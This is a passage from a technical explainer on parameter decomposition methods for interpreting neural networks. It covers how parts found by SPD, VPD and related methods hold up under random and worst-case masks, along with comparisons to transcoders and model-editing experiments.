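| All | 2 + 8 − 9.7 = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| The six only | 2 | 0.88 |
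| The six and the opposing parts | 2 − 9.7 = −7.7 | about 0.0005 |
| The six, with everything else at half strength | 2 + 4 − 4.85 = 1.15 | 0.76 |

Removing everything except the six parts makes the prediction more confident, because the opposing parts disappear along with the supporting ones. Random masks weaken both groups by about the same amount, so the balance between them changes little. Worst-case masks remove the supporting parts and keep the opposing ones, which shows that the model was relying on the supporting parts. This agrees with Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation that the six parts do not suppress pathways leading to other words. Random masks raised the real network's probability above 0.895 instead of lowering it, so the network is more complicated than the sum.

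Comparing the masked model's whole output with the target model's would penalise this overconfidence. The masked model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, while the target model gives it 0.586, so the KL divergence is at least 0.32 however the remaining probability is divided among other words. Bushnaq and colleagues' pruning method can use KL divergence, but for these prompts they chose to reward the one token instead.

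The paper cites the high scores of sets found without worst-case masks as further evidence that these sets misrepresent the model. This argument is weak, because the 150-part set scores even higher under importance masks, at 1.000. A score above the target model's mainly reflects what the search rewards. The collapse under worst-case masks is much better evidence.

The same reward also limits what the 150 parts can explain. Marking a part as important only forces it to stay on, so marking parts that favour other words does not increase the reward. Those unmarked parts are among the reasons the target model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586. The 150 parts may show most of what supports "her", but they do not explain why its probability is not higher.

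### Scores that training can inflate

The pruning search could change only the importances. Training a whole decomposition on importance masks can also change the parts, which gives it far more freedom. Importance masks involve no randomness, so a predictor can use them to precisely set the strength of every part on every input.

Suppose the target output on some input is 0.4. A badly chosen part contributes 1 and another contributes −0.6, so together they give the right answer. The predictor gives the first part an importance of 0.4 and the second an importance of 0. Under importance masks, the output is then 0.4 and the error is zero. On another input, the target output might be 0.7, and the predictor can give the first part an importance of 0.7. The error is again zero, but the predictor has computed the answer itself, and the parts show nothing about how the network computes it.

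This arrangement produces errors when the masks are random. On the first input, the first part's mask varies between 0.4 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 1. The squared error averages 0.06 and reaches 0.36 with the worst masks. The predictor can still influence the average strength of each part, but it can no longer set an exact value.

This is why VPD's training leaves out importance masks. Bushnaq and colleagues consider random-mask losses harder to cheat in this way, and worst-case losses harder still. A good result under importance masks is weak evidence for a pruned set like the six parts, because the search found them by maximising this kind of score.

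### Sufficient sets and complete accounts

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem probably affects any method that finds a small working subset of a large network using masks other than worst-case ones. That would include a large share of the research on circuits. They are especially doubtful about methods that learn a mask and then remove parts with that same mask, as the search for the six parts did. They think circuits found this way are very unlikely to keep working under worst-case masks.

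Whether that is a fault depends on what the circuit is supposed to show. A set of parts is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. A complete account also has to include everything the intact model depends on. The six parts are sufficient for predicting "her", and their failure under worst-case masks doesn't contradict this, because sufficiency concerns only the case where all the other parts are removed. Someone looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour could reasonably prefer six parts to 150, but would be wrong to conclude that the model does not use the other parts.

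The bracket prompt is more direct evidence that this conclusion can be wrong, because the key test involves no optimiser. The target model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.015 when the researchers removed the relevant parts of the second attention layer's output from the otherwise intact model. When they removed the same parts from the 158-part set, the probability was 0.021 under worst-case masks, close to the 0.015 in the otherwise intact model, but stayed at about 1.000 under importance masks. Someone relying on importance masks would have concluded that these parts were dispensable, although the model could hardly make the prediction without them.

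This supports the warning about incomplete accounts, but it doesn't show how often published circuits have the problem, because the evidence comes from a few prompts, one small model and parts found by VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods for learning masks used sets of inputs instead of single ones. A circuit that has to work on thousands of inputs is less able to rely on the peculiarities of one sentence. Some methods also remove whole neurons or attention heads and replace their activations with an average or with activations from another input, so the resulting circuits don't describe what happens when a head runs at 40% strength.

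Worst-case masks may also be too severe on a single prompt. VPD's main training is meant to look for masks that do damage across many inputs, but pruning for one prompt uses only that input. Restricting the optimiser to parts that were already important only partly makes up for this. Some of the collapse to below 0.0005 could therefore come from interference that few researchers would want to include in an explanation.

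The bracket experiment suggests that any circuit presented as complete can be checked more simply by removing groups of unlisted parts from the intact model, one group at a time. If the behaviour changes, the circuit omits something the model depends on. No change is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because the remaining parts may be compensating for the removed ones.

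## Does training against the most damaging masks remove the hidden reliance?

Training against worst-case masks reduces hidden reliance but does not remove it. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, it led to much better predictions at low mask values than a control run that used only random masks. But a long enough search still finds permitted masks that ruin the output. Some of this damage may come from interference that a good decomposition could ignore, but how much is unclear.

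### Searching for damaging masks

VPD keeps SPD's formula for masks, m = g + (1 − g)r. For one of its losses, an optimiser chooses the numbers r instead of drawing them at random. A part with an importance of 1 still stays whole, so the optimiser can only weaken parts as far as their importances allow. Each update has four steps:

1. The network runs with the current masks, and VPD measures the KL divergence between its output and the target model's.
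2. A backward pass calculates how the divergence would change if each r changed slightly.
3. The optimiser moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence. This is gradient ascent, the opposite of what training does to the parts and the predictor.
4. Any r that has gone below 0 becomes 0, and any r above 1 becomes 1.

The earlier pair of parts that contribute +1 and −1 shows how quickly this can work. Both have an importance of 0, so their masks equal r₁ and r₂ and the squared error is (r₁ − r₂)². Suppose each update moves r by half its gradient:

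| | r₁ | r₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| After one update | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| After two updates | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| After three updates | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Without the limits, the last update would have taken the two numbers to 1.9 and −0.8. Training then adjusts the parts and the predictor to reduce the error under these masks.

Gradient ascent can also expose the signal spread over 100 parts, as long as the step that reads the signal isn't perfectly sharp. If the output stays the same until the signal drops below 0.3, the gradient is zero and the optimiser has no direction to follow. If the output begins to change slightly before that, weakening any of the parts increases the error, so the optimiser lowers all 100 draws together. VPD's optimiser moves each draw by roughly 0.01 per update, so a signal that starts at 0.5 would fall below 0.3 after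 about 20 updates. Random masks bring the signal that low less than once in a trillion draws.

The penalty no longer makes it better to leave all 100 parts unmarked. With the earlier penalty weight of 0.003, giving 50 parts an importance of 1 would add 0.15 to the loss and keep the signal at 0.5 or more under every permitted mask. Leaving all 100 unmarked would add about 0.5, because the squared error would be close to 1 and the worst-case loss has weight 0.5.

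### Draws that carry over

VPD keeps one set of draws throughout training and updates it three times per training step, because starting a new search for every batch would take a lot of computation. The first two updates only strengthen the attack. The third uses the same run of the network that trains the parts and the predictor.

Each batch has 64 sequences of 512 tokens. Every position in every sequence has its own draw for each of the 38,912 subcomponents, which makes about 1.3 billion draws. The text changes at each training step, but the draws carry over from the previous step. Three updates move a draw by only about 0.03, so moving it from 1 to 0 takes dozens of steps, each with different text. This should favour masks that do damage on many inputs over masks tuned to one sentence.

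Random masks remain in training with the same weight, 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues report that these masks mainly keep training from stalling early on, and also keep it from neglecting the average case. Training may stall because a part the optimiser has removed completely learns nothing from the worst-case loss, while random masks still train it.

Both losses mask a random selection of the 24 matrices at each position. The count masked is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 24.

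Training also masks the remainder, the matrix for whatever the subcomponents fail to capture, in the same way. Without masking, the remainder could hold complicated mechanisms, because it can have any rank. If removing it harms the network's performance, training has to move the useful weights into subcomponents.

A further penalty, with a weight of ten million, keeps the remainder small. At the end of training it accounted for about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6, although the average squared entry of the remainder was only 0.0000024. Bushnaq and colleagues say the exact weight matters little and that setting it too high is usually safe.

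### How well the decomposition withstands attack

To evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch, because the draws used in training might have become stuck. They also restrict the optimiser to one draw per part, shared across every input in the batch.

The finished decomposition had an average KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks and 0.93 under worst-case masks. Because KL divergence is an average of log(p/q), these figures mean that the masked model typically gives a token about 79% of the target model's probability under random masks and 40% under worst-case masks. The random masks covered only a random selection of the 24 matrices, which probably makes their KL divergence lower than it would be with all of them masked.

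In a separate test on 128 sequences, they varied the number of updates:

| Updates by the optimiser | KL divergence | Typical probability, relative to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 8, so the networks in the last two rows are confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the target model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67, presumably because this leaves the token embeddings in place and the network mostly repeats its input.

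A part with an importance of 0 is therefore not necessarily removable in the strict sense, meaning under every permitted mask. The output holds up fairly well when parts marked as unimportant are removed at random, and moderately well when a short attack chooses which of them to remove. But some combinations of these removals destroy the output even though every important part stays in place.

The table also doesn't give the true worst case. Gradient ascent can find damaging masks but can't prove that no worse ones exist, and the divergence was still rising at 320 updates. A worst-case score for a decomposition therefore means little without the number of updates used to find it.

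### Why complete robustness is the wrong goal

Bushnaq and colleagues would like VPD to withstand much stronger attacks, but they argue that it should not have to withstand every attack, because idle circuits cause interference, as in the earlier example with 1,000 circuits. A smaller version of that example shows how much more damage worst-case masks do than random ones.

Suppose a network has 100 circuits that it isn't using on some input. Half of them add 0.02 to the output and half subtract 0.02, so they cancel out. If independent random masks, each with a standard deviation of about 0.29, weaken the circuits, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 × 0.29, or about 0.06. But if an optimiser keeps the 50 positive circuits and removes the 50 negative ones, the output shifts by 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, about 17 times the typical shift under random masks.

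Requiring full robustness would make the explanation of this input much longer. To limit the largest possible shift to 0.1, a decomposition could leave at most five positive and five negative circuits unmarked. It would have to mark the other 90 as important, although each one barely affects the output and their combined effect is zero.

Attacks on a network's inputs may exploit the same kind of interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be a major reason tiny changes to an input, such as an image, can fool a network. In their small test networks, training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. VPD can't reduce interference this way because the target model's weights are frozen. It can only split the weights differently or mark more parts as important.

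Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the 90 circuits affect the output, so a description that leaves them out is inaccurate. They say such a description is still mostly faithful to the network, and that the gain in brevity is usually worth the loss of accuracy, because the omitted circuits matter only under very particular masks on very particular inputs.

### Does sharing the draws solve the problem?

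The restriction to one draw per part is meant to separate systematic faults from interference. This is easier because inputs can share the same draws and still have different masks. If r is 0 for every part, each part's mask equals its importance, so every input loses exactly the parts that it supposedly doesn't need. A signal spread over many unmarked parts would disappear on every input that uses it. The optimiser can find this fault by moving the draws in the same direction for all inputs.

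Interference usually requires different draws for different inputs. Suppose the signs of the 100 unused circuits vary independently from one input to the next. Draws that shift one input by 1.0 would typically shift another by only about 0.1. An optimiser can look for a compromise, but a standard estimate for random matrices limits the average squared error over N inputs to about

0.01 × (1 + √(100/N))².

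For 128 inputs, this is 0.036, compared with 1.0 when the optimiser attacks a single input. Removing a random half of the circuits gives 0.01. Sharing therefore takes away most of the optimiser's advantage in this simple case.

If interference in the language model were equally independent, sharing should have worked even better there. The 128 sequences contain 65,536 positions, and about 10,000 subcomponents are in regular use. By the same estimate, the optimiser could do only about twice as much damage, in squared error, as removing a random half of those subcomponents. But the KL divergence rose from 0.83 to 40.2 as the attack got longer.

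So something else must cause the damage. The model may still rely on parts marked as unimportant, which is the fault VPD was meant to fix. Interference may also repeat across inputs, since the same words and patterns recur often in ordinary text. Another possibility is that small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

There is some reason to suspect fine-tuned interference. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend shrinking each update in proportion to the number of updates. If the longer attacks followed this rule, their draws could adjust more precisely than those in the 20-update attack but could not move further in total. That would fit masks that exploit delicate balances, although finding a systematic fault could also take many small steps.

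Testing the masks on new text would help to settle this, because the published figures measure the damage on the same batch used to optimise the masks. If the masks were equally harmful on a second batch, the fault would be systematic, but if the damage mostly disappeared, the masks would have been fitted to details of the first batch.

Sharing the draws can also hide real faults. The optimiser maximises the average divergence over the batch, so a mask that adds 10 to the divergence at one position in 1,000 raises that average by only 0.01. A researcher who wants to edit how a model handles a rare but dangerous request would care about that position. Sharing the draws is a reasonable way to discount interference, but a good score with them doesn't guarantee that removal is safe on rare inputs.

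### How much robustness is enough?

If the standard is the removals someone would actually perform, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, the masks used to merge explanations are one clear candidate. The VPD paper proposes directing the optimiser towards similar combinations, built from the parts that matter on other inputs in the same batch.

This would be a more relevant test than an unrestricted search, because people would use such masks in practice. It would also be easy to interpret, since a failure would mean that two particular explanations don't combine. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this purpose.

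The current test may also be too strict because it masks each subcomponent separately. Suppose two subcomponents belong to the same component and cancel each other on inputs that don't need it. Removing the whole component would be harmless on those inputs, but the optimiser can do damage by removing only one of the two. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so the optimiser has no information about which ones belong together. Nobody has established how much of the damage comes from splitting components.

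Another proposal is for a predictor to rank parts by how much accuracy the network loses without them, rather than divide them into important and unimportant with a single cut-off. A researcher could then choose a short, approximate explanation or a longer one that withstands more removals. This would make the trade-off explicit, but someone would still have to decide how much error is acceptable for a given use.

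### Costs and results on larger models

Each training step runs the masked network forward and backward four times, once with random masks and three times for the attack. Training with random masks alone would need only one such run. The 1.3 billion draws also take up memory, and the optimiser stores two running averages for each. Deeper models may need more updates per step.

The attack also adds settings to tune. Bushnaq and colleagues list six that usually need adjusting for a new model. The three that need the most work are the weight of the importance penalty and the learning rates for the decomposition and the attack. The right learning rate for the attack depends on the one for the decomposition, so researchers can't tune the two separately.

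The optimiser may also get stuck. If the two draws for the cancelling pair are equal, the gradient is zero and neither moves, although the worst masks are at opposite corners. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training could trap the carried-over draws in a similar position, which would make the worst-case loss look low without making the decomposition robust. At the end of training, the carried-over draws gave a divergence of 0.57, while a new search gave 0.93. A weakened attack could explain this gap, but the two measurements also differed in which matrices were masked and how the inputs shared draws.

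*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong post that announced VPD, described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for large models. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports less encouraging results from applying VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models: GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was shown five text examples, four of which activated the same part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2-small, but only 0.20 and 0.22 on the other two.

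The researchers also tested whether training with masks helped at all. They used a version of VPD with an extra loss on the matrix's own output, and then removed both the random and the worst-case masking losses:

| Model | Odd-one-out score with masks | Without masks | Editing score with masks | Without masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
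| Qwen-3-8B | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The editing score comes from the deletion test described earlier, where a score of 1 is no better than deleting random parts. Masking improved the score in all three models, but most of the improvements were small and left the score poor. Because the researchers removed both masking losses together, we can't tell what the worst-case masks contributed. They also used the same VPD loss weights and learning rates for all three models, which Bushnaq and colleagues say need tuning for each model. Better tuning might have helped, but needing it makes VPD harder to use on large models.

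Decomposing only the parts of a network that process a chosen kind of text takes less compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, did this for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, using the same 67-million-parameter model. On CSS, their method applies worst-case masks to both the unimportant subcomponents and the remainder. On other text, it leaves the remainder fully on, so the remainder can hold all the mechanisms that aren't needed for CSS.

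This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The average KL divergence under worst-case masks was 0.45, and about 90 parts were important at a time instead of 205. Worst-case training seems to work better on a narrower task, but CSS is more repetitive than general text and may be easier to decompose.

Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that redundant mechanisms remain a problem for both the full and the targeted method. Even a perfect worst-case test would miss a part that the network uses if another part marked as important can do the same job.

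## How well do the parts found in language models survive removal?

The largest language model with a full VPD decomposition has 67 million parameters. Removing every part marked as unimportant makes its predictions moderately worse, and random masks, which only weaken those parts, do about half as much damage. There is much less evidence for larger models, and most of it comes from removing important parts rather than those marked as unimportant.

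### SPD on transformers

In 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a toy transformer with two attention layers, with one head each. Its input is a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token, S, appears once at a random position and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed S the first time. If the sequence contains "S Q" and ends in S, the answer is Q. The first layer marks Q as a token that follows S, and the second copies Q to the final position.

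Christensen and Smith ran SPD with their attention-based importance predictors and their extra loss on importance masks. Of the 100 subcomponents available for each of six matrices, SPD used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the answer to the final position. About five of the 11 were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs several because the model must distinguish 128 possible answers. The active subcomponents appeared mostly at the positions where the two-step solution needs them.

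After training, they removed the unimportant parts from all the matrices together, and then from one matrix at a time. The KL divergence was only about 0.0001 in both cases. They report no score for random masks, although training used them, and they did not search for worst-case masks. Removal barely changed the output, but it changed the first layer's attention pattern considerably, with a KL divergence of 0.385. Training compared only the prediction at the final position, which probably left attention at many other positions free to change.

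For GPT-2-small, Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can build a new, smaller circuit from weights that GPT-2 doesn't use for these sentences. For example, a few parts in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the output, bypassing GPT-2's own mechanism. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this, with many active parts in the last layer and very few elsewhere. Their loss on random subsets of layers makes such a circuit harder to build, because it has to work alongside original layers.

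The finished decomposition had 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first MLP layer (a layer of neurons that follows attention), two of them responded to "obe" and "Bryant" and one to "Woods". To suppress a subcomponent, they edited the original matrix:

W′ = W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ

Here û and v̂ are the subcomponent's two vectors, scaled to length 1. The edits made the correct sport much less likely and had far less effect on 100 other factual sentences. For Bryant, suppressing the parts for both names worked best, apparently because either name is enough for the model to predict the sport.

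These edits test parts marked as important, so they show that those parts matter, but not that the network can do without the others. The formula also removes anything that other subcomponents contribute along the same two directions, so it isn't quite the removal that SPD trains for.

### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the matrices that hold about 28 million of their language model's parameters, but not the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, about 10,000 were in use at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above 0, including 92 in the last layer and 19 in the second.

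They then measured how well the masked model predicts text using cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. Every masked version leaves out the remainder.

| Parts that remain | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the right token, relative to the target model | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
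| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 99% | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 88% | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 79% | 12% |
| Importance masks | 2.99 | 76% | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 73% | 8% |

The last column compares each version with the target model's own training. A value of 27% means that the target model had the same cross-entropy as that version after 27% of its training. Cross-entropy falls slowly late in training, so an increase of 0.01 corresponds to losing 18% of the compute.

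Few researchers report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that scored 10% on it when it replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. Their decomposition scores about the same while replacing 24 matrices, though in a far smaller model. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

Randomly masking the unimportant parts raises the cross-entropy from 2.72 to 2.84, and removing them entirely raises it to 2.94, so these parts contribute something. Full removal does more damage because random masks leave each part at half strength on average, so the network keeps about half of what the parts contribute.

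Random masks raise cross-entropy a little over half as much as full removal does. For small changes, cross-entropy rises roughly with the square of the change in the model's output. If the unimportant parts all pushed the output in one direction, random masks would act like leaving them at half strength and do a quarter of the damage of full removal. If each part affected something different, random masks would do a third of the damage, since (1 − m)² averages 1/3. Some of the excess over these predictions may come from parts that cancel each other out, because random masks upset the balance and full removal doesn't. Random masks also weaken parts with fractional importances, which the full-removal test keeps whole.

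About 9,800 of the subcomponents in use are marked as unimportant at a typical position. Each may matter very little, but removing them together lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. The model therefore has a hidden reliance on them, though the damage is mild compared with the collapse under long worst-case attacks. This figure is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show whether the damage is spread evenly or concentrated in a few predictions.

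### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in cross-entropy. At the same sparsity, VPD increased it less than either kind of transcoder, whichever way the researchers counted active parts.

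This comparison favoured VPD, because its training preserves the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders learn to match the output of each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, using three ways of replacing the layers. Each transcoder could receive the original model's activations, or activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, or it could be the only replacement in an otherwise intact model. They then tested each transcoder under conditions it had not trained on:

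| Training of the per-layer transcoders | Increase in cross-entropy, same conditions | Increase, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with altered activations |
| Altered activations | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

VPD raised the cross-entropy by between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three conditions. The best transcoders did better than VPD when they were trained and tested on the same kind of activations. For example, with 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained and tested on original activations raised the cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But a transcoder trained on altered activations can learn to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, and this correction makes performance worse when those errors are absent.

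Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its masked layers, which keep the original architecture and use a subset of the original weights. They also credit its training, which masks random selections of matrices and so includes situations similar to all three tests. No transcoder in the comparison was trained on such a mixture, so it isn't clear which of these advantages matters more. VPD's increases here are larger than the 0.23 from removing unimportant parts throughout the model, but the two sets of figures probably come from different settings, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

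Parameter decomposition should also resist feature splitting, as it did in the toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this on the language model by running VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders given more features used nearly all of them.

### Do separate runs find the same parts?

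Even if parts survive removal, another run of the same method may find different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions that differed only in their random seeds. They measured agreement using the mean max cosine similarity from the toy-model tests, but matched parts between runs.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, input vectors v | 0.52 |
| VPD, output vectors u | 0.48 |
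| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |

Before training, VPD's vectors score about 0.13 and its whole subcomponents score 0.01, so the trained runs agree far more than they would by chance. But the agreement is modest, and ordinary transcoders are much more consistent.

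The low agreement may be harmless, because a mechanism with several dimensions can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, as the identity matrix can in the toy models. If so, agreement should be high once the pieces are grouped into components, but grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Removal tests couldn't distinguish between them, because all of them could pass.

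The low agreement also weakens another argument that VPD avoids feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57% of the features in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in other runs, which could keep that percentage low even if VPD did split features. The steady number of active subcomponents is better evidence that it doesn't.

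Agreement seems to be higher for narrow tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the parts of the same model that process "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two common lines of Python code. Two runs produced very similar input vectors and slightly less similar output vectors in some attention matrices. They also decomposed each line separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

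### Editing a model with its parts

Parts that do one thing should be useful for editing a model. For the emoticon edit, Bushnaq and colleagues chose one of six subcomponents that respond to an emoticon's first character. They suspect that the model's last layer caused some of the edit's side effects, because that layer processes the new signal before the model makes its prediction.

Later in 2026, one of VPD's creators tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German by changing a single number, the strength of one subcomponent. The aim was to make German predictions no better than uniform guessing while raising the cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. This took about four tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for low-rank adapters. The four-token figure is partly misleading, because the decomposition and the search for a suitable subcomponent had already used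 German text.

The training penalised damage to English but not to other languages. The adapters often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, while the single-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched. It still damaged Italian, which the subcomponent turned out to respond to as well. An earlier attempt had adjusted 16 subcomponents and caused more damage. Most of their labels mentioned foreign languages in general, so the researcher switched to the one whose label mentioned only German.

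The best edit made the subcomponent's strength negative, which pushed predictions the opposite way. VPD only trains parts to survive masks between 0 and 1, so training with VPD doesn't guarantee how the model behaves at a negative strength. The result is evidence that the subcomponent has a fairly specific role, but it doesn't show that removing the subcomponent is harmless on other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested removal more directly in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They again used the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model normally completes with "np" and "pd". When they removed the subcomponents specific to one line, the model no longer gave that line's completion, but its predictions on general text were almost unchanged, with KL divergences below 0.01. They also swapped the output vectors of two pairs of subcomponents,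 after which the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np".

This worked because their training included ordinary text as well as the two lines. They also tried decomposing the model on the two lines alone, much as Christensen and Smith had done with two sentences. The resulting parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text. Activations from a few prompts cover only a small part of the space the model normally uses, and training doesn't constrain how the parts behave outside it. A good score on the chosen prompts is therefore weak evidence that the parts can be removed safely on other text.

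The CSS decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model supports the same conclusion on a broader task. When Vigouroux and Sharkey kept only the 1,638 CSS subcomponents, the KL divergence was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. They couldn't erase CSS by removing all 1,638, because many of them also handle other text. Removing individual subcomponents that rarely respond outside CSS worsened predictions on CSS and barely changed predictions on other text.

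Removing a larger group of subcomponents can break much more than the intended behaviour. Mayner divided the 67-million-parameter model's subcomponents into 1,024 groups that tend to be important together, and selected groups for particular behaviours. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", where the expected next word is "her". With only the selected groups switched on, the model recovered 99.9% of the difference in the log-probability of "her" between having every subcomponent off and having every subcomponent on.

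Removing those groups from the full model lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, which made the word less likely than under uniform guessing. Mayner compared these groups with two alternative groupings based on gradients, which recovered almost none of the prediction on this prompt but did much less damage to unrelated text when removed. The groups based on importance therefore contain the parts necessary for predicting the pronoun, along with parts necessary for much else.

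### Circuits that are almost always in use

Critics have asked whether parameter decomposition favours circuits that the network rarely uses. One reader of the VPD announcement argued that the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits are probably useful on many. For example, a circuit for deception might be active rarely during pretraining but much more often after later training.

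One of VPD's creators replied that the method does find frequently used parts. In the language model's second attention layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Bushnaq and colleagues removed subcomponents of the query matrix one at a time, and only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The creator conceded that it would be hard to separate several circuits in one layer with VPD if the network used all of them on every token. If the circuits were sometimes unused, separating them would lower the training loss, although the optimiser might fail to find that solution.

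A calculation supports this. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one mechanisms, and each is needed independently on a fraction p of tokens. If each part contains one mechanism, the importances add up to 2p per token on average. If each part mixes both mechanisms, both parts are important whenever either mechanism is needed, and the total is 4p − 2p². Separating the mechanisms saves 2p(1 − p). This saving is largest when p is 50%, is about 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%, and is zero only when the network always uses both mechanisms or never uses either.

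VPD's extra penalty on frequent use gives the objection some support. If a part is important n times in a batch, the penalty for each use is 1 + λ log₂(1 + n) times the ordinary penalty, where λ is the relative weight of the extra penalty. With λ = 0.5, the value *Weights Read and Write Features* used for its VPD runs, and a batch of 32,768 token positions, this multiplier is about 8.5 for a part that is important everywhere and 3.5 for one that is important once in a thousand positions. To be worth keeping, the constantly used part has to reduce the error by about 2.4 times as much per use as the rarely used one. A circuit that makes a small difference everywhere is therefore more likely to be marked as unimportant.

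### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published a full VPD decomposition of a model with billions of parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied VPD to single matrices in models of up to eight billion parameters, mostly with poor results. The paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), did much better. On one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, ASPD scored 0.57 on the odd-one-out test and VPD 0.22. On the deletion test, where deleting random parts scores 1, ASPD scored 6.7 and VPD 0.9.

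ASPD learns a set of sparse activation features along with the parts, and switches each part on only when its feature is active. The active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output, which gives training a more direct signal in a deep model. But ASPD switches off all the inactive parts together, so it never tests whether they are harmless in other combinations. It also doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights.

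The same researchers applied ASPD to all 72 matrices in GPT-2-small's layers, with 442,368 parts in total. They looked for a known circuit that predicts which of two names should come next in a sentence. Removing one pair of parts from the weights of an attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit relies on. Like Christensen and Smith's edits, this shows that the chosen parts matter.

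*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, a collection of edited models on Hugging Face, applies another approach to a still larger model. It includes a version of Qwen3.5-27B with one matrix replaced by two sparse factors. Even with 75% of the factors' entries set to zero, the cross-entropy changed by less than 0.001. The same entries are zero on every input, so this tests whether one matrix can be compressed, not whether a model can do without different parts on different inputs.

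## Do other methods that train with random removal produce removable parts?

Researchers were removing parts of networks at random during training long before SPD, and their methods do produce removable parts, at least for the kind of removal used in training. Most of these methods change the network so that it works without certain parts. Others leave the network frozen, as SPD does, and search for a small set of parts that can do one task alone.

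We can compare these methods by whether training changes the network itself, whether the chance of removal depends on the part or the input, and which removals researchers test afterwards. In SPD, the target model stays frozen, and the range of permitted masks depends on both the part and the input.

### Dropout and backup copies

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which omits each hidden unit with probability one half on each training case while the network's weights train. Dropout was designed to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with several specific others, not to find parts to remove. People normally run the trained network with all its units.

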